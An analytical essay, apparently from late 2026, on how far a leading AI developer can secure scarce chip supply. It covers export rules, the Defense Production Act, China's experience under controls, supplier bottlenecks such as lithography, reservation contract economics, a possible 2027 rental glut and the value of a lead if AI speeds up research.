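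Export licences can't stop an American developer from filling a data centre in Ohio, because the chips don't leave the country, but they could delay its foreign sites. If a leading developer planned to put a fifth of its new chips abroad, refusing every licence would at most deprive it of that fifth. It could install many of those chips in the United States instead if it found enough buildings with power.

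The GAIN AI Act passed the Senate in October 2025 as part of the defence bill. Amazon and Microsoft supported it, but Nvidia opposed it, saying the company never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world. The final bill omitted the proposal, but the Commerce Department then adopted a version of the idea. In January 2026, it said it would consider licences to sell Nvidia's H200, an improved H100, in China if the seller showed that American buyers had enough supply and that the Chinese orders wouldn't take foundry capacity from them. Sales to China also couldn't exceed half of American sales, measured in computing power. By early December 2026, Congress was weighing stricter chip controls for its next defence bill, according to The Washington Sun.

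Rules like these give American buyers priority over Chinese ones, but they don't favor one American developer over another. If the rules freed up many chips, the leader could buy most of them.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the only one of the three that could take chips from a domestic leader. A supplier must fill a government order with a priority rating before its ordinary orders, and the Act protects it from lawsuits by customers whose orders it then fails to fill on time. A developer's purchase contract with Nvidia would offer little protection against such an order.

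Government priority orders have displaced other customers before. In December 2020, the American government's priority orders for covid-19 vaccines took over production slots at Catalent, a contract drug manufacturer. Horizon Therapeutics had booked some of those slots for Tepezza, its drug for an eye disease, and patients faced a shortage. Horizon lost the slots because it needed the same scarce factory capacity, not because the government was trying to harm it.

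Using the Act to hold back a particular AI developer would be much harder. The president can control how the civilian market distributes a material only after finding that it is scarce, that national defence depends on it, and that the government can't meet defence needs otherwise without seriously disrupting the market. The order would also have to serve national defence. A government that wanted powerful AI for defence might well hire the leading developer to provide it, and the leader would then get its chips ahead of everyone else.

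### China as a test of denied supply

Chinese AI developers have worked under American chip controls since October 2022. They have enough money and talent to compete, so their progress is the best available evidence of what happens when capable developers can't buy all the chips they want.

Chinese AI developers describe chips as their main obstacle. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026, Justin Lin, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal of compute to research on its next generation of models.

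Even so, Chinese models haven't fallen as far behind as one might expect from their hardware. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that about 75% of the computing power in the GPU clusters it tracked was in the United States and 15% in China. At the recent growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, that fivefold gap equals 21 months of growth. But Epoch AI found in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In December 2026, the best Chinese models were still some months behind.

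The comparison is rough because Epoch AI tracked only a fraction of the world's clusters and compared countries rather than companies. It also counted chips by location, so it missed those that Chinese companies rented abroad.

An American rule meant to restrict that renting took effect on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, wanted to stop companies from getting around the limits through data centres in third countries (BIS (2026)). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or to their subsidiaries.

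The threshold is low, equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. OpenAI had about 2,300 times as many H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each. An H100 scores about 15,800. An operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a Chinese customer's work among several linked data centres, because the rule counts them together.

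Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that the chips will end up in China. American companies building there are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments. A leading American developer would therefore be able to expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian cloud company.

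Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, thinks that losing overseas access entirely would double the time between its major releases to a year or more, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times in November.

How far Moonshot would fall behind depends on how much progress each release makes. If yearly releases caught up with the frontier as well as half-yearly ones do now, Moonshot would be up to six months further behind just before each launch, but the gap wouldn't keep growing. If each yearly release made only as much progress as a half-yearly one does now, Moonshot would fall another six months behind every year. The forecast is Moonshot's own, and the rule is too new for anyone to know whether the forecast is right.

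Chinese companies are also struggling to get the Nvidia chips that they are allowed to buy. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order* summarises a Bloomberg report that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and others have ordered $70 billion of the RTX Pro 5500, a workstation GPU that complies with the export rules. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expect Nvidia to deliver about 1% of these GPUs over the next few months, which at $11,000 each is about 64,000 out of 6.4 million.

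The cause is Nvidia's limited production, not a refused licence. A supplier's decision about what to manufacture can evidently keep chips from a customer almost as effectively as a government ban. The $70 billion in orders probably overstates the shortfall, because buyers tend to inflate their orders in a shortage. Earlier reports had put the orders at $35 billion. A rule putting American buyers first would also free up very few chips, because the GPUs going to China are worth about $700 million, or 0.6% of Nvidia's revenue in the October quarter.

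Chinese policy, as well as American policy, limits how many Nvidia chips Chinese developers have. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed for China. The Chinese government wants them to use domestic accelerators such as Huawei's, even though these are generally less capable. China has therefore accepted some of the gap in compute in order to build its own chip industry.

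### Why an American leader would be a different case

The most important difference is that Chinese developers are following a leader. They can see which methods work at the frontier and read published research. Some also train their models on the answers of a stronger one (distillation). This saves them compute that the leader had to use to find out what works. A leader short of chips would have nobody ahead of it to copy, so a given shortage might slow its research more than we would expect from China's seven-month lag.

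An American leader could also lose its researchers and customers faster than a Chinese developer would. If Anthropic suddenly lost a third of its compute, its customers could switch to OpenAI or Google the same day, and its researchers could join a rival in the same city. Many Chinese companies can't easily use American models, so Chinese developers keep some customers even when their models are worse.

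In other respects, the American leader would be safer. The controls on China apply to a whole country and to nearly every maker of advanced chips, and they have lasted for years. If Google or SpaceX restricted Anthropic's compute, Anthropic would still have its other hosts. The leader would also keep the chips it already had under long contracts. No single host could cut off all of the leader's new chips. If they were all cut off for a year, the leader would fall well behind a rival that had started with the same 20% of the world's compute and kept that share. At the recent growth rate, the rival would end the year with 2.5 times as much compute as the leader.

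China's experience is also weak evidence of how quickly a shortage takes effect, because Chinese companies stockpiled chips before each round of controls, smuggled some in afterwards and rented others abroad. A leader that received 90 days' notice in the middle of a training run would have much less time to adjust.

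## How long can a hold on supply last?

A leader's hold on supply can weaken even if no supplier or government acts against it. Reserving chips holds rivals back only while chips are scarce and rivals have no substitute. Meanwhile, suppliers build factories, rivals look for substitutes, and the reserved chips age.

### How quickly suppliers can add capacity

| Input | Typical time to add more | Example |
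|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | Two to three years | Amkor's Korean expansion, announced in October 2026, is due by the end of 2028 |
| Memory | Two to four years | Micron began building a factory in Idaho in 2023 and, in late 2025, expected its first wafers in mid-2027 |
| Processor wafers | Two to three years for the factory alone | TSMC's customers were already asking in 2025 for wafers it could supply only in 2027 |
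| Lithography machines | Output grows by about 10% a year | About 70 machines in 2026, 80 in 2027 and just over 100 in 2030 |

The estimates for wafers and lithography machines come from Dylan Patel. By comparison, he says, Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months, although getting electricity can take much longer.

Huang told Dwarkesh Patel in April that no chip bottleneck lasts more than two or three years. In his view, suppliers only need to be convinced that the demand is real, and "once you can build one, you can build ten".

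The shortage of advanced packaging supports Huang. In September 2023, Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said it could meet only about 80% of its customers' packaging needs and expected the problem to ease within a year and a half. TSMC more than doubled its capacity in 2024 but still could not meet demand that autumn. By April 2026, Huang thought packaging was in "fairly good shape". The shortage had lasted between two and three years, longer than Liu expected but within Huang's limit.

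Nvidia kept its lead even after the shortage ended. Analysts expected it to take about 60% of TSMC's main type of packaging in 2026. By then, wafers and memory were the scarcer inputs, and Nvidia had ordered those early too.

Packaging was also one of the easier shortages to fix. Dylan Patel says it is a much simpler process than making the chips. For wafers and memory, AI chipmakers could at first take over capacity that had served phones and personal computers. Much less of that capacity is left to take over now that Nvidia is the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix.

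### Will lithography machines set the limit?

Dylan Patel expects the main bottleneck to move to lithography, the printing of circuit patterns on wafers, by 2028 or 2029. The most advanced chips need lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which cost $300–400 million each.

His estimate starts with the 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre chips needed for a gigawatt of Rubin equipment. Each wafer goes through an ultraviolet machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. Memory and other chips bring the total to roughly 2 million. A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it completes about 590,000 passes a year. Making a gigawatt of equipment each year therefore takes about 3.5 machines.

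Dylan Patel expects chipmakers to have about 700 of these machines by the end of the decade, enough for 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has spoken of wanting a gigawatt a week, or 52 a year, and Patel thinks Anthropic and Google will each need about as much. If half the machines made chips for phones, computers and other products, only 100 gigawatts a year would be left for the whole AI industry.

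But 100 gigawatts is more than three times the roughly 30 gigawatts that all chipmakers could supply in 2027. Even under this limit, supply could grow by about 50% a year until 2030, so a leader would have to buy much more each year to hold its share. After 2030, 100 new machines a year would increase the total by only 14%. A hold on supply would then be worth more, because slow growth prolongs a lead.

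Huang and Dylan Patel disagree about how fast ASML could expand. Huang says that if TSMC believes in the demand, ASML will too, and there will be plenty of machines within a few years. Patel expects ASML's suppliers to slow it down. Each machine needs about 18 nearly perfect mirrors and lenses from the German company Zeiss, where he thinks fewer than a thousand specialists do this work. He also says that most of the more than 10,000 companies in ASML's supply chain don't believe AI will need anything like 200 gigawatts a year.

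So far ASML's expansion looks more like Patel's forecast than Huang's. But Patel's limit is probably somewhat too low, because for simplicity he ignored improvements in the machines, which have more than doubled in capability since the early models. An announcement that ASML plans to make well over 100 machines a year would be good evidence for Huang's view.

### Ways around a reservation

Custom chips are the best-tested substitute for Nvidia's accelerators. Dwarkesh Patel pointed out to Huang that Google's TPUs had trained Claude and Gemini, arguably two of the world's three best models. Amazon was running nearly 500,000 Trainium 2 chips for Anthropic by October 2025. OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is much less proven. In early December, The Information reported that OpenAI was in talks to install it in an SB Energy data centre.

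Huang argues that custom chips are less adaptable than Nvidia's. He says transistors improve by only about 25% a year, so large gains have to come from new algorithms, which are easier to develop on a flexible chip. Dwarkesh Patel replied that the largest customers write much of their own low-level software, and that OpenAI's software also works with other accelerators. The success of Claude and Gemini suggests that a developer can reach the frontier without Nvidia's flexibility if it has enough engineers, which a smaller developer may not. Custom chips still depend on wafers and memory, much of which Nvidia has already reserved.

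Older accelerators are available immediately, but they are much worse at some jobs. A large model runs on many chips, and data move far more slowly between chips than inside one. Dylan Patel gives rough speeds of tens of terabytes a second within a chip, about one terabyte a second between chips in a rack and a tenth of a terabyte a second between racks. Newer systems keep more of the work inside each chip and rack. When the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5 ran at 100 tokens (pieces of text) a second, Blackwell did about 20 times as much work as the previous generation, Hopper, although its raw calculating speed is only two or three times as high.

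Dwarkesh Patel suggested going further and making new AI chips in old 7-nanometre factories. Dylan Patel thought this might happen if compute became scarce enough, but considered it unlikely because such chips would lose even more time passing data to one another.

Companies still rent old chips. *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) reports that H200s were renting for about $6.53 an hour in late November. Developers can use them for small experiments and for customers who don't need fast answers.

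Rivals can also rent the spare servers that some startups are trying to sublet. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) summarises The Information's report on this small but growing market, in which developers try to cover the cost of servers that sit idle between training runs. One seller is a well-known startup with income of tens of millions of dollars a month, so the surplus isn't coming only from failing companies.

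SpaceX is offering a much larger block of about 50,000 H200s. Anthropic won't renew its lease on them, and SpaceX wants new tenants for early 2027. The block equals about 4% of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025. It would greatly increase a small developer's compute but add little to Google's.

Better software lets a rival do more with the chips it has. Dylan Patel says GPT-5.4 is cheaper to run than GPT-4 partly because it uses fewer of its parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for each piece of text. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with half the leader's compute could match the leader's current model eight months later, though by then the leader would have used the same improvements to train a better one.

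Efficiency hasn't made chips easier to get either. Parekh reports that rents for the B200, a Blackwell GPU, rose 48% between late August and late November, while Anthropic's prices per token fell 49%. Cheaper AI seems to have attracted enough new use to offset the efficiency gains.

### How fast reserved chips age

Nvidia now releases a new system about every year. Kerravala reports that its plans are set through Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. Nvidia gave the revenue figures below in August.

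| Generation | Shipments began | Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt | Nvidia's claimed efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2022 | $18 billion | |
| Blackwell | Late 2024 | $25 billion | 30–50 times Hopper |
| Vera Rubin | August 2026 | $40 billion | 30 times Blackwell Ultra, per megawatt |
| Vera Rubin Ultra | Planned for 2027 | | |
| Feynman | Planned for 2028 | | |

If these gains applied to all work, a Hopper GPU would be nearly worthless by now, but rents show a much smaller loss. SpaceX asks $10–12 an hour for a Blackwell GPU and about $5 for an H200, so one new generation has cut the old chip's value by roughly half. Nvidia's figures probably describe the jobs that suit each new system best, and the shortage also supports the price of old chips.

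Dylan Patel estimates that Nvidia's chips get three or four times faster every two years while their price rises by 50–100%, so a dollar buys between 1.5 and 2.7 times as much compute after two years. If the true figure is about two, a rival that spends the same amount as the leader but two years later gets twice as much compute, and one that spends it four years later gets four times as much. The leader's advantage is that it had the use of its chips during those years.

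A reservation stays useful longer if it isn't tied to particular chips. Nvidia's supply agreements run to the end of the decade, so they can cover parts for chips it hasn't released yet. The Portsmouth site can likewise house several generations of equipment. But a developer that has leased 100,000 Hopper GPUs for five years can't swap them for newer chips unless its contract allows it.

### When a reservation becomes a burden

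Under a take-or-pay contract, a developer keeps paying the agreed price even if the market price falls. Suppose a leading developer reserves 100,000 accelerators for three years at $6 an hour each, and each accelerator brings in $12 per hour of use before rent (the figures are invented). The developer owes about $5.3 billion a year, or $15.8 billion in total.

If the leader had waited, it would have got no chips in the first year. In the second and third years, when the market price falls to $4, it could have rented only the chips it needed. The table compares its profit over the three years, ignoring all costs other than rent.

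| Average use | Signing early | Waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $15.8 billion | $14.0 billion |
| 90% | $12.6 billion | $12.6 billion |
| 80% | $9.5 billion | $11.2 billion |
| 60% | $3.2 billion | $8.4 billion |

The leader would have done better to wait if it used less than 90% of the reserved capacity. The general rule for this case is

break-even use = cost of the contract / (first year's income + later rent avoided)

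The contract costs $6 an hour for each accelerator, or $18 when the hourly rates for the three years are added together. On the same basis, an accelerator in constant use brings in $12 in the first year and saves $8 of rent over the next two, so the contract breaks even at 90% use (18/20). If the market price fell only to $5 an hour, the break-even would be 82%. At $3 it would be 100%, and below $3 the leader would have done better to wait, even if it had used every chip all the time.

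The early chips may be worth more to the leader than the revenue they bring in. If a research lead made the first year's use worth $20 an hour, the break-even would drop to 64%. A developer that expects AI research to speed up soon can therefore justify a contract that would look reckless for an ordinary cloud customer.

Subletting also reduces the risk. If the leader used 80% of its capacity, it could rent out the rest for $6 an hour in the first year and $4 in the next two. Its profit would rise to $11.9 billion, more than the $11.2 billion from waiting. But many developers would probably have spare chips at the same time, and their offers would push the rent down further.

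Suppliers face the same problem. Nvidia made large commitments to its suppliers during the 2021 chip shortage. When demand fell short in the summer of 2022, it took a charge of about $1.3 billion, mainly for inventory. Its supply commitments are now $390 billion, and EconoTimes reports another $102 billion in agreements with cloud companies and data-centre leases. If demand fell, Nvidia would have a strong reason to sell its chips cheaply to anyone who could use them, including the leader's rivals.

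### Will there be a glut in 2027?

MacCarthy (2026), in *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers*, accepts that AI data centres are scarce now but expects companies to build more than their customers will need, as happened with railways and internet networks. He predicts a collapse in prices and a recession. Those earlier booms show that investors can badly overbuild for a technology that turns out to be useful. They don't show when a glut of data centres would arrive, so MacCarthy could be right even if Nvidia is right that supply will be short until at least January 2028.

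Other signs of weaker demand appeared in late November, when SemiAnalysis told clients that rents were starting to cool. SpaceX had cut the price of small Blackwell clusters from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12, about what large customers already paid. It was also offering the H200s that Anthropic was giving up, at 23% below the market price. TMTPost's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, a Chinese news item about the same SemiAnalysis report, gives the same figures.

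Market rents fell too. Parekh cites an index of actual rental deals in which rents for the B300, a newer Blackwell GPU, had fallen 24% since mid-October. Rents for the H200 had fallen 16% from their recent peak, and rents for the B200 had fallen about 9% since early November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply".

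Some of this looks like the end of a price spike. Even after the B200's rental price fell, it was still far higher than in August. Anthropic's decision doesn't prove that it needs less compute, since it had already told investors it planned to replace expensive short-term capacity with long-term contracts. The 50,000 H200s are also only about 15% of the roughly 325,000 GPUs it was renting from SpaceX in the summer.

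More supply is coming. The new American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies may send some chips intended for south-east Asia back to the United States. In June the bank JPMorgan estimated that shipments of AI chips would rise by 43% in 2027, from 16.3 million to 23.3 million, compared with a 61% rise in 2026. Each new chip also does more work. These figures alone don't suggest a glut, because customers' forecasts in August implied they wanted to spend twice as much on Nvidia's products.

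What happens next also depends on how much data centre space is built. *Datacenters 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecasts 43 gigawatts of new data centres in 2027, while the investor Brad Gerstner guessed about 25. The paper counts more than 24 gigawatts in advanced construction at just 40 campuses, most of them more than half finished, so Gerstner's guess looks low. If the paper is right, the roughly 30 gigawatts of chips won't fill the new space, and chips will be the scarcer input. If Gerstner is right, some chips will sit in warehouses for lack of space.

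Rents on chips that are already running have been falling, which is better evidence of a surplus than unsold servers are. Servers could go unsold because there are too few buildings to house them rather than because demand is too low, but a shortage of buildings should push those rents up.

The surplus may be confined to small clusters, since Musk says rents for large, connected ones are rising. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026) reports that clusters of at least 1,024 GPUs are still hard to get, even at a premium. But SpaceX's discount on a block of 50,000 H200s suggests size alone doesn't keep rents high when the chips are old.

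In 2027, cheaper old chips and small clusters look more likely than a glut of all computing capacity. Nvidia benefits when people expect a shortage, but it repeated its forecast of 75% growth in December, after rents had begun to fall. A few weeks of lower rents don't show that the forecast is wrong. The evidence would be much stronger if rents for large blocks of the newest chips also fell for several months.

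Even a partial surplus would help startups and university researchers get compute. A leader's hold over other frontier developers would last longer, because those developers compete for the newest chips.

### What a short lead is worth if research speeds up

A hold on chip supply probably lasts between one and three years, unless the leader keeps renewing it. Contracts can run much longer, but by then new factories will have opened and two or three generations of chips will have come out. Whether one to three years is a long time depends on how fast AI improves.

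In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden forecast what would happen once AI could do all the work of AI research. They estimated about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress, at the recent pace, in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in a year. They assumed that the developer got no additional chips, so all the progress came from better software.

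The leader in the earlier example ended up with 1.84 times the compute it would otherwise have had. While people still do an important part of the research, the extra chips raise its research output by 30–40%. After a year at today's pace, it would have gained four or five months on a rival without them. If AI did all the research and the rival made the equivalent of three years of progress at today's pace in one year, the leader might make about 5.5, a gain of 2.5 years.

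That is close to an upper limit, because it assumes that progress rises in proportion to research effort. Discoveries usually get harder as the easy ones run out, and the leader would reach the harder ones first. The rival might also copy the leader's methods or hire its researchers. Still, the lead could be several times larger than the one the same chips would give today.

New supply would also arrive more slowly relative to research. A chip factory takes two or three years to build, and AI can probably speed up construction less than it can speed up software research. If research were going three times as fast, a rival waiting two years for a new factory would miss as much progress as used to take six years.

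Old chips might even gain value. Dwarkesh Patel noted that some estimates put the calculating speed of a human brain close to that of an H100. These estimates are extremely rough, but if an H100 could do the work of someone paid $100,000 a year, it would be worth about $11 an hour, more than the $6.53 an H200 rented for in late November. A leader with old contracts would then have cheap labour that its rivals couldn't match, and much of the talk of a glut would look mistaken.

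The timing matters as much as the speed. According to Dwarkesh Patel, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was saying in early 2026 that "a data center of geniuses" was about two years away and certainly no more than five, which means between early 2028 and early 2031. The early date falls just after the period for which Nvidia has forecast a shortage, so a leader that had bought heavily in 2026 and 2027 would still have most of its advantage. By 2031 those chips would be several generations old, and to have an advantage the leader would need to control new capacity in 2029 and 2030. Lithography machines may be the scarcest input in those years, and nobody has yet shown that a developer can reserve them.
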